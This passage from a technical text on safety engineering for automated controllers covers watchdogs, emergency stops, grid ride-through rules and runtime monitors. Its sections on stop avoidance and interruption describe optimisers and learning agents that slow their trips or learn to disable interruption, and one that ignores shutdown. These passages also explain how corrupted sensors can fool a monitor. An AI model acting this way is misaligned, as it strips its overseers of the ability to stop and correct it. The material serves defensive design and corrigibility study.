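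Extra channels can also stop a healthy plant. When either of two thermometers can trip the chiller, one false reading cuts off the cooling. Many plants therefore fit three sensors and require two to agree before a trip, accepting a somewhat higher probability of failure on demand. Voting doesn't help if the same disturbance affects every sensor. In a 2004 Delta IV Heavy launch listed in the Aerospace article, bubbles in the propellant made the sensors indicate that the fuel had run out, and the first stage shut down too early.

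### Watchdogs

A watchdog detects a narrower kind of fault, a program that has stopped running properly. Hackaday's *Preventing Embedded Fails with Watchdogs* (2019) describes it as a failsafe that resets a device when, for example, its code enters an endless loop. The simplest type is a countdown timer that a working program restarts every second or so. If the count reaches zero, the watchdog resets the processor or switches off its outputs.

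A faulty program may keep restarting the watchdog's countdown. A windowed watchdog therefore accepts the restart signal only between, say, 0.8 and 1.2 seconds after the last one, so it also catches a program that skips half its work and finishes early. A question-and-answer watchdog sends a changing number and must receive the correct reply within the window. If computing that reply requires results from each of the program's main tasks, a program that has missed a task or corrupted its arithmetic will send the wrong reply.

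What sends the signal matters as much as the type of watchdog. If a background task on the chiller's computer signals every second, the watchdog does nothing even when the solver has been stuck for three hours, and the plant keeps following an old plan. The signal should depend on fresh measurements and a completed solution. Designers also have to decide what happens after a reset, because the same fault may recur. One option is to count the resets and switch the chiller to a simple thermostat after the third.

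None of these watchdogs tests whether a decision is sensible. An optimiser that solves on time and answers every watchdog question correctly passes them all, even if it empties the tank each evening. To catch this, engineers need to monitor the optimiser's behaviour or limit its actions.

A limit of that second kind might have saved Clementine, a US Defense Department spacecraft that mapped the Moon in 1994. On 7 May, four days after controllers sent it towards an asteroid, a computer problem made a thruster fire until the propellant ran out, according to NASA's mission history. The spacecraft tumbled out of control and could not make the asteroid flyby.

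Accounts differ on the watchdog. The Aerospace article describes software that should have stopped excessive firing but could not run because the computer had frozen. NASA's *Redundant Verification of Critical Command Timing* (1997) appears to describe the same loss, although its summary does not name the spacecraft. It says that a software upload left out a correction for a faulty countdown timer, and that the project had planned an independent watchdog timer but never built it for lack of resources. The two accounts are compatible if Clementine had a watchdog in software but none in separate hardware. In both, nothing outside the computer could stop the firing.

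The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Clementine Mission* (1997) records numerous computer crashes during the flight and a 22-month development schedule that left too little time to finish and test the flight software.

Engineers on the next asteroid mission, NEAR, learned from this and built the watchdog timer into hard-wired circuitry. In December 1998 NEAR's computer crashed in a similar way and its thrusters fired thousands of times, but the timer cut off each firing and the spacecraft survived. Because the timer limited how long a thruster could fire, it could have ended an overlong firing whether the computer had frozen or had commanded it.

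NEAR survived but arrived 13 months late. *The NEAR Rendezvous*, a 1999 report on the incident, puts the fuel consumed at 29 kg, which left little or no margin for the mission. The timer limited each firing but not the total, the same gap as in the original 737 MAX software. A hard-wired cap on total firing time would have saved fuel, although one set too low could have kept the spacecraft from regaining control.

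### Emergency stops

A trip acts on a measurement, whereas an emergency stop depends on a person who sees trouble and presses a button. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways of stopping:

| Stop category | What happens to the power | Allowed for an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut immediately | Yes |
| 1 | Kept on to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cut | Yes |
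| 2 | Kept on after a controlled stop | No |

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest working parts, but an abrupt loss of power can itself create a hazard. In the chiller plant, cutting the pump and compressor together leaves still water against very cold tubes, where it may freeze. A category 1 stop would shut off the compressor at once, run the pump for another minute and then cut power to the pump. That final cut must happen even if the controlled stop fails, so a separate timer usually enforces it.

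The emergency stop button has to stay latched until somebody resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. This matters with an optimiser because the program may still be running and sending the compressor an "on" command. A person who has checked the plant should give a new start command.

The control screen at Buncefield displayed a red stop button that was supposed to close all the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. For two of the three incoming pipelines, supervisors could stop the flow in an emergency only by telephoning another terminal or using a manual call point on the neighbouring site. The high-level switch could also have stopped these pipelines, but it was disabled. Even if the button had worked, somebody would first have had to notice that the tank was overfilling, and the valves might then have taken several minutes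 to close, so an emergency stop can supplement automatic protection but cannot replace it.

### Speed, separation and force limits for robots

A robot that shares its workspace with people needs limits that act while it moves, because it would get little done if it stopped whenever somebody came into the room. ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation. The 2025 edition adds rules for shared workspaces that were previously in a separate technical specification, and states the requirements for safety functions more explicitly.

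The standard distinguishes a safety-rated limit from an ordinary setting in the motion planner. Safety-rated hardware and software, usually with two channels that check each other, measure the robot's speed or position and stop the robot if the measurement exceeds the limit. The planner cannot raise that limit to finish a job sooner.

With speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance to the nearest person, and the robot has to be able to stop before they meet. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

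$$S=v_h(t_r+t_s)+v_r t_r+d_s+m$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot and $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person. The sensors and controls take $t_r$ to react, and the robot then takes $t_s$ to stop, travelling a distance $d_s$. The margin $m$ covers measurement errors and a hand that reaches in before the sensors detect it.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the usual assumption, and the robot moves at 1 metre per second. If the controls react in 0.1 seconds, the robot stops in 0.4 seconds over 0.2 metres and the margin is 0.2 metres, the minimum distance between them is 1.3 metres. If the robot moves at half the speed with the same deceleration, the distance falls to 0.78 metres. A planner that includes this rule can slow the robot when someone comes within 1.3 metres and keep it working, whereas a planner without it keeps commanding full speed, so the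 safety system repeatedly stops the robot.

Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the force below the level that would cause pain or injury. The limits depend on the part of the body, and are lower when the robot clamps someone against a fixed object than when it strikes them briefly and they can move away. They apply to the robot with its tool and load. If the moving mass doubles, the speed has to fall by about 30% to keep the same kinetic energy. A force-limited arm is still dangerous if it carries a knife, so the safety assessment has to be repeated when the tool changes.

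## Limiting how a machine protects itself

A machine that shuts down to protect itself can harm the larger system it belongs to. The clearest examples come from electricity grids, where thousands of machines are exposed to the same disturbance and many have similar settings. A grid can easily handle the loss of one 2 MW chiller, but if machines drawing 1,500 MW disconnect within a second, generators are left producing far more power than customers use, and frequency and voltage rise. If generators disconnect instead, frequency falls.

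Grid operators and regulators limit this kind of self-protection with ride-through rules, which set the voltage and frequency ranges in which a machine must stay connected and keep operating, and for how long. Outside those limits, the machine is allowed, but not required, to disconnect.

### Solar plants that disconnected too soon

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in Southern California caused 15 faults on nearby transmission lines. The worst was a short circuit on a 500 kV line at 11:45, which protective equipment cleared in about 41 milliseconds, as it should. Solar plants then cut their output by 1,178 MW, although the fault had not disconnected any of them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid. Its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) traces most of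 the loss to settings in the inverters, the devices that turn the panels' direct current into alternating current.

Inverters cut about 700 MW of generation because they miscalculated the grid's frequency. The fault distorted the voltage wave, from which the inverters calculated a frequency of 57 Hz or less. They were set to trip after 10 milliseconds at that frequency, which is shorter than the 17 milliseconds one cycle takes at 60 Hz. The grid's actual frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. Many manufacturers believed that NERC's standard required an instant trip at 57 Hz, but it only permitted one.

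Another 450 MW or so came from "momentary cessation", in which an inverter stays connected but stops supplying current while the voltage is more than 10% above or below normal. These inverters took about two minutes to return to full output. A further 100 MW tripped on excess direct current, which the manufacturers had not yet explained.

The grid operators found 11 such events between August 2016 and May 2017. NERC recommended that inverters delay frequency trips long enough for the distortion to pass, and that they wait no more than five seconds before starting to restore their output.

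### Data centres that counted voltage dips

Data centres have batteries that take over when the grid voltage dips, and most return to grid power soon after it recovers. Some also count the dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, they switch to backup power and stay there until somebody reconnects them by hand.

NERC's *Incident Review* describes the failure of a lightning arrester on a 230 kV line in the eastern United States on 10 July 2024. Automatic equipment tried three times from each end to put the line back into service, and the failed arrester caused another short circuit nearly every time. Nearby customers saw six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of data-centre load left the grid and stayed off for hours. The customers' own controls disconnected all of the load that was lost,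 about 1,500 MW in total.

The grid coped with the loss. Frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, and operators brought the voltage down from 7% above normal. The loss came from two schemes that were each reasonable alone. Repeated attempts to restore a line are useful because many faults are brief, and a data centre has good reason to disconnect from a supply that keeps failing, but neither side had allowed for the other's settings.

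A larger event followed on 22 July 2026 in Northern Virginia. After a line failed, data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power to protect themselves. Losing that load raised the voltage, which triggered protection that disconnected another 1,099 MW. The total load of PJM, the regional grid operator, fell by about 3,800 MW, its largest loss of this kind.

### Ride-through rules in 2026

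Texas has a detailed rule for new data centres and other large computing loads, which took effect on 1 August 2026. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), from the state's grid operator, gives these minimum times:

| Condition at the site's grid connection | Must stay connected for at least |
|---|---|
| Voltage above 120% of normal | No minimum |
| Voltage above 110% and up to 120% | 1 second |
| Voltage 90% to 110% | Continuously |
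| Voltage 80% to just under 90% | 2 seconds |
| Voltage 50% to just under 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Voltage 35% to just under 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Voltage below 35% | 0.15 seconds |
| Frequency 58.8 to 61.2 Hz | Continuously |
| Frequency 57.5 to just under 58.8 Hz, or above 61.2 and up to 63 Hz | 299 seconds |
| Frequency outside 57.5 to 63 Hz | No minimum |

A site may stay connected but cut its consumption during a deep voltage dip. It must return to at least 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering. Cooling equipment may trip when the voltage falls below 35%.

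The rule also addresses the two faults that caused the earlier events. It forbids trips based on an instantaneous frequency reading, so it would have prohibited the Blue Cut settings. It also forbids sites from disconnecting merely because they have counted several voltage dips, if they were required to ride through each one. If equipment makes such a counter unavoidable, the site must withstand at least six dips in 90 seconds. In July 2024 the voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal six times in 82 seconds, so a site that followed this rule would have stayed connected.

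Industrial customers and cryptocurrency miners argued that ERCOT had no authority to impose such requirements on them, and other critics doubted that suitable equipment was available. Sites operating by 14 November 2025, and some that had signed their connection agreements by then, are exempt unless they make a major modification. ERCOT's *Trending Topic Ride Through* (2026) adds that exempt sites may have to reduce their demand at times to protect the grid.

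Solar, wind and battery plants have a separate national standard, NERC's *Frequency and Voltage Ride-through Requirements for Inverter-based Resources*. FERC, the federal energy regulator, approved it in *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025). A plant must normally restore its output within one second of the voltage returning to its normal range, and must ride through up to four voltage deviations in ten seconds. Owners of existing plants can get an exemption only if they would have to replace hardware to comply. The deadline for the first design evaluations is October 2026, according to the *January 27 2026 meeting recap* (2026) from ESIG, an association of grid engineers.

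No national ride-through rule for data centres was in force by late 2026. NERC's first standards for computing loads, which would cover sites of 50 MW or more, passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). PJM expected these standards to leave out ride-through limits, which would follow in 2027. In November, PJM asked FERC to approve its own ride-through rules, which would take effect on 16 January 2027 and give existing sites a year to comply (PJM, 2026).

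An optimiser that can move a site to backup power needs these limits among its own constraints. Its objective includes damage to the site but not disturbance to the grid, so the plan it rates best may be to disconnect the site at the first dip. Protection settings outside the optimiser also need checking, because ERCOT requires them to be as wide as the equipment allows, even if that exceeds the minimum times in the table.

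### Making the battery reserve a constraint

Other machines need some self-protection to do their jobs. If a robot runs out of battery in a corridor, somebody has to fetch it. If its designers rewarded it for stored energy, more charge would always score better, and with a large enough reward the robot would never leave its dock.

Notomista and Egerstedt (2021), in *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, make the stored energy a constraint and enforce it with control barrier functions, as in the filter for the chiller's tank. In a simple version, the function could be

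$$h=E-E_{\min}-c\,d$$

where $E$ is the energy in the battery, $E_{\min}$ is the reserve, $d$ is the distance to the dock and $c$ is the energy used per metre. The robot must keep $h$ at zero or above.

An inspection robot might have a 100 Wh battery with a 10 Wh reserve and use 0.1 Wh per metre. Each metre away from the dock reduces $h$ by 0.2 Wh, half for the energy used and half for the longer journey back. The robot can therefore travel at most 450 metres from the dock, where it has 55 Wh left and needs 45 Wh to return. From there, $h$ stays at zero only if the robot drives straight back. On a job 100 metres away, the constraint has little effect and extra charge adds no reward, so the controller has no incentive to keep collecting it.

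Notomista and Egerstedt tested their method on two tasks, exploring an area and keeping watch over it. They ran the tasks in simulation and on a team of wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory that researchers can use remotely. The robots could work for longer than one battery charge lasts because the controller made them recharge in time. This shows that the method works on real machines, though a flat laboratory floor makes energy use easy to predict. If mud doubled the inspection robot's consumption on the way back, its 55 Wh would run out after 275 metres, 175 metres short of the dock.

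The constraint also assumes that the dock is free. If another robot occupies it for ten minutes and waiting uses 1.2 Wh a minute, the inspection robot needs 12 Wh, more than its whole reserve. The engineer can raise the reserve or schedule use of the dock, and can set an upper limit on charge so that no robot stays docked longer than its work requires.

The battery limit has to rank below an emergency stop. If someone presses the stop button when the robot is 200 metres from the dock, the robot must stay where it is, even if its battery runs flat. Otherwise it could keep moving to protect its battery reserve after a person had told it to stop.

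### When avoiding a stop pays

The prices in its objective can give an optimiser a similar reason. In the chiller plant, suppose there is a 2% chance each week that a trip stops the chiller, and the objective counts each stop as a £10,000 cost. The expected cost is £200 a week. Running a second pump costs £50 a week and halves the chance of a stop, which reduces the expected cost by £100. This saves £50 overall, so the optimiser runs the pump. If the objective gives a stop no cost, the pump adds £50 with no return, so the optimiser leaves it off.

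In general, avoidance lowers the total when

$$(p_0-p_1)\,C>c$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the chances of a stop before and after, $C$ is the cost of a stop in the objective and $c$ is the cost of avoiding it. Here the pump pays for itself whenever $C$ is above £5,000.

The owner would probably approve of the pump, which keeps water moving and makes freezing less likely. But the same calculation would also favour making the trip slower to respond. Suppose a quarter of the stops each prevent £100,000 of damage, and slowing the trip costs £50, like the pump, and blocks half of all stops, whether or not they are needed. The optimiser's score improves by £50, as it does with the pump. The owner saves £100 on stops and spends £50, but the extra 0.25% chance of damage adds an expected loss of £250, leaving the owner £200 a week worse off. If slowing the trip only requires changing a setting, it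 costs nothing and scores higher than the pump.

Deleting the £10,000 penalty may not remove the incentive, because other parts of the objective can still make a stop costly. If the objective prices under-cooling at £500 per MWh, a day without the chiller and with an empty tank costs £12,000. The stop saves about £1,600 of electricity, so its net cost is £10,400 even without a stop penalty. If under-cooling has no price, the stop appears to save £1,600, and the optimiser gains from causing one.

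One remedy is to count each stopped hour at the cost the plan had predicted without a stop. A stop then doesn't change the total, so the controller gains nothing by causing or avoiding one. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines this approach, known as utility indifference, and points out that an indifferent agent also has no reason to keep its shutdown button working. In a plant, people can maintain and test the trip instead. A simpler remedy for model predictive control is to leave stops out of the model, as in the basic chiller controller, which compares only plans in which it keeps running.

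An optimiser that does not account for stops still needs its own hard limit well inside the trip setting. If the trip acts at 3 °C, a hard limit at 6 °C reduces the number of stops without rewarding the optimiser for defeating the trip.

### Learning from interruptions

A controller that learns from experience can learn that being stopped reduces its reward, even if nobody programs in a penalty for stops. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying is more valuable, but when it rains a person has to stop the robot and bring it in. Suppose sorting earns 6 points a day, while carrying earns 10 on dry days and nothing on rainy days. If it rains on half of days, the interruptions lower the average for carrying to 5 points, which changes the robot's task, so it learns to stay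 indoors.

They call a learner safely interruptible if its behaviour approaches what would have been best without interruptions. To achieve this, they treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy, so the learner does not count it as a consequence of its own choices. Whether this works depends on how the program updates its estimates. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the estimated value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After receiving reward $r$ and reaching state $s'$, two common methods move that estimate towards different targets:

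$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on later rewards. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best available next action, whatever the robot actually does, so forcing the robot back indoors does not lower the estimated value of going out. Sarsa uses the action taken, even if a person forced it, so interruptions affect its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that a modified Sarsa can be too.

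The proofs for these two methods assume a finite number of states and actions, and a robot that keeps trying every action in every state. Interruptions can become more reliable over time, but not so quickly that they prevent this exploration. A real plant has continuous states, and its owner will not allow endless experiments. The results also describe only long-run behaviour, so they give no bound on behaviour during training.

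In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues tested two learning programs in a small simulated maze where the programs could be interrupted unless they pressed a button. The program based on Q-learning ignored the button, but the other, which learned from the actions it actually took, learned to press it.

A further objection to safe interruptibility is that interruptions can carry useful information. A safely interruptible warehouse robot does not learn to avoid interruptions, so it keeps going out in the rain, and someone has to fetch it each time. If a chiller's controller left every trip out of its learning, it would learn nothing about freezing. This is another reason to state the physical limit separately instead of expecting the controller to infer it from stops.

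### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a machine that reasons about why a person might stop it. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the machine off. The action has a value $U$ to the person, who knows that value, while the machine has only a probability distribution over it. If the person always stops harmful actions and allows good ones, waiting is worth

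$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

The right-hand side is the best the machine can do without asking, so waiting is never worse. Waiting is strictly better when, by the machine's estimate, the action could do either good or harm.

Suppose a change to the chiller's schedule has a 70% chance of being worth £200 to the owner and a 30% chance of costing £300. Acting at once is worth £50 on average, and switching off is worth nothing. Waiting for an operator who always decides correctly is worth £140 on average. If the operator decides wrongly a fifth of the time, waiting is worth £94. Acting without permission is better than waiting only if the error rate exceeds about 39%.

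The result is much weaker when the machine is confident. If it estimates a 99% chance of a good outcome, acting at once is worth £195, and waiting is better only if the operator is wrong less than about 1.5% of the time. A machine that is certain gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect operator, and loses by waiting for a fallible one. Its confidence may also be misplaced. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows that a machine with a mistaken model of what people want can have reason to ignore a shutdown command.

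Most industrial optimisers treat the tariff and penalties in their objective as correct and do not treat a stop as evidence of a mistake. Clark's argument about early shutdown also assumes a settled goal, but Clark accepts that an agent truly uncertain of its objective would have an incentive to allow itself to be stopped, provided it is well calibrated and the people involved are rational.

Clark also notes that his argument does not cover agents with incomplete preferences, and cites Thornley's proposal to build them. In that proposal, an agent has no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so it would not give up anything to change the timing. Reliably training a machine to have such preferences is a separate problem. For a conventional optimiser, an engineer can get much of the same effect by removing stops from the objective.

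### Keeping stops out of the score and out of reach

In the stop-avoidance calculation, an engineer can control the objective's penalty for a stop and the actions that change how likely a stop is. This suggests two design rules.

The engineer should first keep stops out of the optimiser's score by removing explicit penalties, checking for indirect ones such as lost production, and making sure a stop does not count as a saving. A restart penalty that protects the compressor is better written as a limit on the number of starts. This limit should apply only to starts the optimiser chooses, so it can never delay a trip. The owner can still reduce nuisance stops by fitting a better pump or moving the operating limit, but a person makes that decision after looking at what would change.

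The engineer should then keep the stop circuit out of the controller's reach. The optimiser should not be able to write to the trip's setting, sensor calibration, delay, bypass or reset, or control its power supply. A separate relay achieves little if the optimiser's account can change the relay's threshold over the network. This second rule still protects the plant if the first one fails, for example because somebody adds a penalty for downtime to the objective years later.

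An optimiser can also influence a stop indirectly, without access to the stop button, if operators use its forecast to decide whether to stop the chiller. Clark argues that an agent can weaken human control without removing it, by making people less likely to use it. As a simple safeguard, plant operators need raw temperature and level readings from sensors whose display the optimiser cannot alter.

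To check both rules, the engineer can solve the same problem with the stop cost set to zero, £10,000 and £100,000, and list every action that changes. Extra pumping or a warmer set-point makes the hazard less likely. A longer sensor delay, a suppressed alarm or a start timed to follow a reset makes only the stop less likely, so the engineer should remove the controller's permission to take that action.

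## Monitoring the controller and handing over to a backup

An engineer makes those checks at a desk, but tariffs, loads and software change once the plant is running. A monitor compares the controller's behaviour with a stated condition and either reports a breach or acts on it. Reporting is enough for a sub-goal that builds up over weeks, such as keeping a little more in a tank each night than is needed. If a fault will break a limit within a minute, the monitor has to transfer control from the optimiser to a backup.

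### What to record

Seven records cover most of the sub-goals described so far. The right-hand column gives chiller readings that an engineer should look into.

| Record | Reading to look into |
|---|---|
| Stock held against stock needed | 8 MWh in the tank when the forecast calls for 5 |
| Share of a common supply | The chiller takes half the feeder's 4 MW while vehicles queue to charge |
| Slack used | The evening reserve falls short every day, not only after faults |
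| Limits active | The chiller runs at its 2 MW cap all night, every night |
| Filter corrections | The safety filter changes 5% of commands, up from 1% |
| Time near a trip | The water spends three hours a day within 1 °C of the cut-out, up from ten minutes |
| Operator overrides | Operators cut back charging most Fridays |

Stock needed is the cooling that the tank must supply before the next cheap hours, plus any reserve. Without that figure, a full tank before a hot day looks the same as hoarding. Changes in several records at once are more informative than a change in one. If somebody adds a restart penalty and the compressor then starts less often but spends longer near its cut-out, the optimiser has probably begun to avoid stops. The log should include the version of the objective, the tariff and the forecast used for each plan, so that an engineer can re-solve the problem with one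 of them changed.

A count of filter corrections leaves out their size and timing. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) also suggests measuring how far each correction moves the command and whether it happens near a limit. The protective software needs its own records too. The mobile network software described in *The OCUDU dApp Platform* (2026) counts fallbacks by reason and logs missed deadlines, late heartbeat signals and restarts.

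A controller can use up some allowances without breaking any limit. Suppose the compressor is allowed three starts in 24 hours and has used two by 09:00. It is within its limit, but has only one start left for a hot afternoon. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies a check for this problem to vehicles, testing both whether a command is safe now and whether it leaves enough budget to finish the journey.

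### Turning a requirement into a formula

A computer cannot check a rule such as "the tank should not hoard cold". Signal temporal logic is a formal language for stating what measurements must do over time. Its operator $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}$ means "at every moment from $a$ to $b$ hours from now", and $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}$ means "at some moment" in that period. Let $e$ be the surplus in the tank, the stock held minus the stock needed, in MWh. An engineer who will accept a surplus above 1 MWh for less than three hours at a time can write

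$$\varphi=\mathbf{G}_{[0,24]}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}\,(e\le 1)$$

At every moment of the day, in other words, the surplus must be 1 MWh or less at some point in the next three hours. The formula also has a margin, usually called its robustness:

$$\rho=\min_{0\le t\le 24}\;\max_{t\le t'\le t+3}\big(1-e(t')\big)$$

The inner part finds the best moment in each three-hour window, and the outer part picks the worst window of the day. Suppose six hourly readings of the surplus are 0.4, 1.3, 1.8, 1.4, 0.7 and 0.2 MWh, and the surplus stays low for the rest of the day. The worst window runs from the second reading to the fifth, when the surplus has fallen to 0.7 MWh, so the margin is 0.3 MWh. If the fifth reading had been 1.2 MWh, the margin would have been −0.2 MWh and the controller would have broken the rule.

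With a margin of 0.3 MWh, every reading could be wrong by up to that amount without turning the pass into a breach. If the gauges and forecast can be wrong by 0.5 MWh, the pass is doubtful. Tracking the margin over time can also give warning before a breach, for example when it falls from 0.8 to 0.3 MWh over a month.

The monitor may have to wait three hours to confirm a breach of this rule. That delay is harmless when a surplus grows slowly, but it means such a formula cannot be used to trigger an urgent handover.

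### Setting an alarm threshold

The chiller's optimiser sends a command every five minutes, or 288 a day. If the filter normally corrects 1% of them, it averages 2.88 corrections a day. Some days will have more by chance, so the threshold has to be high enough that ordinary variation doesn't trigger the alarm.

The simplest model is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that corrections arrive independently at a steady average rate $\lambda$. The chance of at least $c$ corrections in a day is then

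$$P(X\ge c)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

For $\lambda=2.88$ and $c=9$ this is 0.0029, or about one false alarm a year. If the correction rate rises to 5%, the daily average becomes 14.4 and the alarm sounds on about 95% of days. Nearby thresholds compare as follows:

| Alarm at | False alarms a year | Days with an alarm at 5% | Days with an alarm at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
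| 8 corrections | 3.5 | 97% | 22% |
| 9 corrections | 1.1 | 95% | 13% |
| 10 corrections | 0.3 | 91% | 7% |

The daily alarm is poor at detecting a rate that has only doubled, so a plant can run a weekly alarm alongside it. Setting the weekly alarm at 31 or more corrections gives about 0.8 false alarms a year and detects a doubling in about 94% of weeks, though the alarm can come days later.

Corrections tend to cluster, because whatever causes one is often still there five minutes later. Suppose every cause produces a run of three corrections. The average is still 2.88 corrections a day, but they now come from an average of 0.96 runs, and three runs are enough to set off the alarm. That happens on about 7% of days, so the plant gets 27 false alarms a year instead of one. The engineer can count runs instead and set the alarm at five runs, which brings false alarms back to about one a year.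 But the alarm then detects the rise to 5% on only about half of days, since there are fewer independent events to count. The engineer should check past records to see how corrections cluster before relying on a threshold, and hot weather may need its own threshold.

A plant with 300 alarms that each sound falsely once a year gets nearly one false alarm a day. A real fault is worse because it can set off several alarms at once, and the operator has to work out what caused them. When the chiller stops, for example, the flow, water temperature, tank reserve, slack and filter alarms may all sound within minutes. Engineers can reduce these alarm floods by grouping alarms that share a cause, showing the earliest first and holding back those that need no separate action. The held-back alarms should stay in the log, since one of them may come from a second fault.

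### Simplex and runtime assurance

The usual design for a handover is the Simplex architecture, in which a main controller runs the plant, a monitor watches the plant's state, and a backup controller takes over when a switching rule is met. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while a system runs. Hobbs and colleagues use the broader term runtime assurance, which also covers filters that correct individual commands.

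*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that the backup be simple, verified and able to maintain or recover safety. A second copy of the optimiser would be a poor choice because copies share design faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out. The chiller's backup could be a short program that brings the tank to 4 MWh and then matches the building's load, as far as the 2 MW cap allows. It would ignore the tariff, so it wouldn't fill or empty the tank for profit.

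The monitor has to switch while the plant is still in a state from which the backup can recover. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) calls it a common error to confuse these recoverable states with all the states inside the limits. On the chiller's hot day, for example, a handover at 14:00 with 5 MWh in the tank is too late, because any backup that starts with less than 6 MWh will let the tank fall below its 2 MWh floor.

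As with safety filters, engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance or have the monitor simulate the backup before each command. Simulation errors grow with the length of the recovery, but simulation lets engineers use a backup that nobody has fully verified. Hobbs and colleagues explain that if such a backup fails to find a new safe path, the plant can follow the last path that passed the check until it reaches a known safe state.

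A correct switch to the backup still fails if the backup is too weak. In one of Al-Eryani's simulations, extra traffic overloaded part of a mobile network. The monitor had accurate state information and switched correctly, and the backup could handle 2 additional sessions per period but not 5.

### The time available

Suppose a bad set-point from the optimiser would take the chilled water to its temperature limit in 60 seconds. The monitor reads the temperature every five seconds and waits for $n$ bad readings in a row. Switching takes 10 seconds, and the backup needs another 25 to stop the temperature falling. The handover succeeds only if

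$$5n+10+25<60$$

With three readings the total is 50 seconds, which leaves 10 to spare. Four readings leave 5 seconds, and five leave none. With six the total is 65 seconds, and the water passes its limit before the backup has recovered control.

The monitor waits before switching to the backup because a single reading can be wrong. Suppose it takes 17,280 readings a day, 1% of them are falsely bad, and the errors are independent. If it switched after one bad reading, it would do so about 173 times a day. Requiring three bad readings in a row cuts this to about six times a year, and requiring four cuts it to about once in 16 years. Assuming independence is again optimistic, because a loose wire can give dozens of bad readings in succession.

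The calculation also takes time. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) notes that checks get only a fraction of each control period, since deciding and carrying out the command take up the rest, so fast loops may allow only a few simple checks. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reviews two ways to save time. Some monitors use precomputed formulas to predict only one control period ahead. Others start a longer calculation only when that short prediction leaves the recoverable region, and some use a stored safe plan if the check does not finish in time.

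### When the measurements are wrong

Voting among three thermometers works because when one is wrong, the other two still agree. Al-Eryani extends this to different kinds of measurements, taken over time and combined with a model of the plant.

Suppose that up to $q$ measurement channels may be wrong by any amount, through attack or fault, and that the others have no noise. Al-Eryani's theorem covers a monitor that hands over to the backup only after the plant has really left the region where the main controller may run. This monitor can guarantee safety if and only if the remaining channels still determine the quantity that the safety limit applies to after any $2q$ channels are removed. The number is $2q$ because the same readings can have two explanations, each with a different set of $q$ channels wrong. The "only if" part also assumes that the main controller could drive the plant into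 an unsafe state that the readings don't reveal.

The monitor needs only enough information to judge whether the plant is within its limit, which can be less than the plant's whole state. In a simulated network of six cells, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted channel when each cell had its own limit, and three when the limit applied only to the total load. Adding protected measurements helped even more. With two counters that nobody outside the base stations could alter, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted channel. With a third, it could determine the state without the other six channels, so all six could be wrong.

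A more cautious monitor can switch whenever any state consistent with the readings would be unsafe. Al-Eryani shows that it never misses a real danger, as long as the errors stay within the assumed bounds, but it may switch so often that the main controller hardly runs. To avoid needless switches, the plant must satisfy

$$\gamma\ge\frac{2\bar v}{\tau-\tau_0}$$

where $\bar v$ is the largest noise, $\tau_0$ is the furthest the main controller may go, and $\tau$ is the point at which the monitor switches. The margin $\gamma$ measures how strongly the remaining channels respond to the quantity that matters, after removing the worst $2q$.

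Suppose the tank has three level gauges, each accurate to 0.1 MWh, any one of which may fail completely. Removing two leaves one gauge, so $\gamma$ is 1 and the gap must be at least 0.2 MWh. If the optimiser may run the tank down to 2.5 MWh, the monitor should switch at 2.3 MWh or below. If it switched at 2.4 MWh, a failed gauge could force a handover while the tank was still at or above 2.5 MWh.

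This is a preprint by one author, and the experiments use small, simplified simulations. The theorem also assumes that the same channels stay corrupted throughout and that the monitor reacts without delay. The main lesson is still easy to apply. Before trusting a switching rule, an engineer can cross out every possible set of $2q$ sensors in turn and check whether the rest still determine the quantity in the rule.

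### Giving control back

Suppose the monitor switches to the backup when the tank falls below 2.5 MWh and returns control to the optimiser as soon as the level rises above that. The optimiser turns the chiller off to save money, and the backup turns it on again. With a command every five minutes, control could switch at every command, and the compressor could start 144 times a day.

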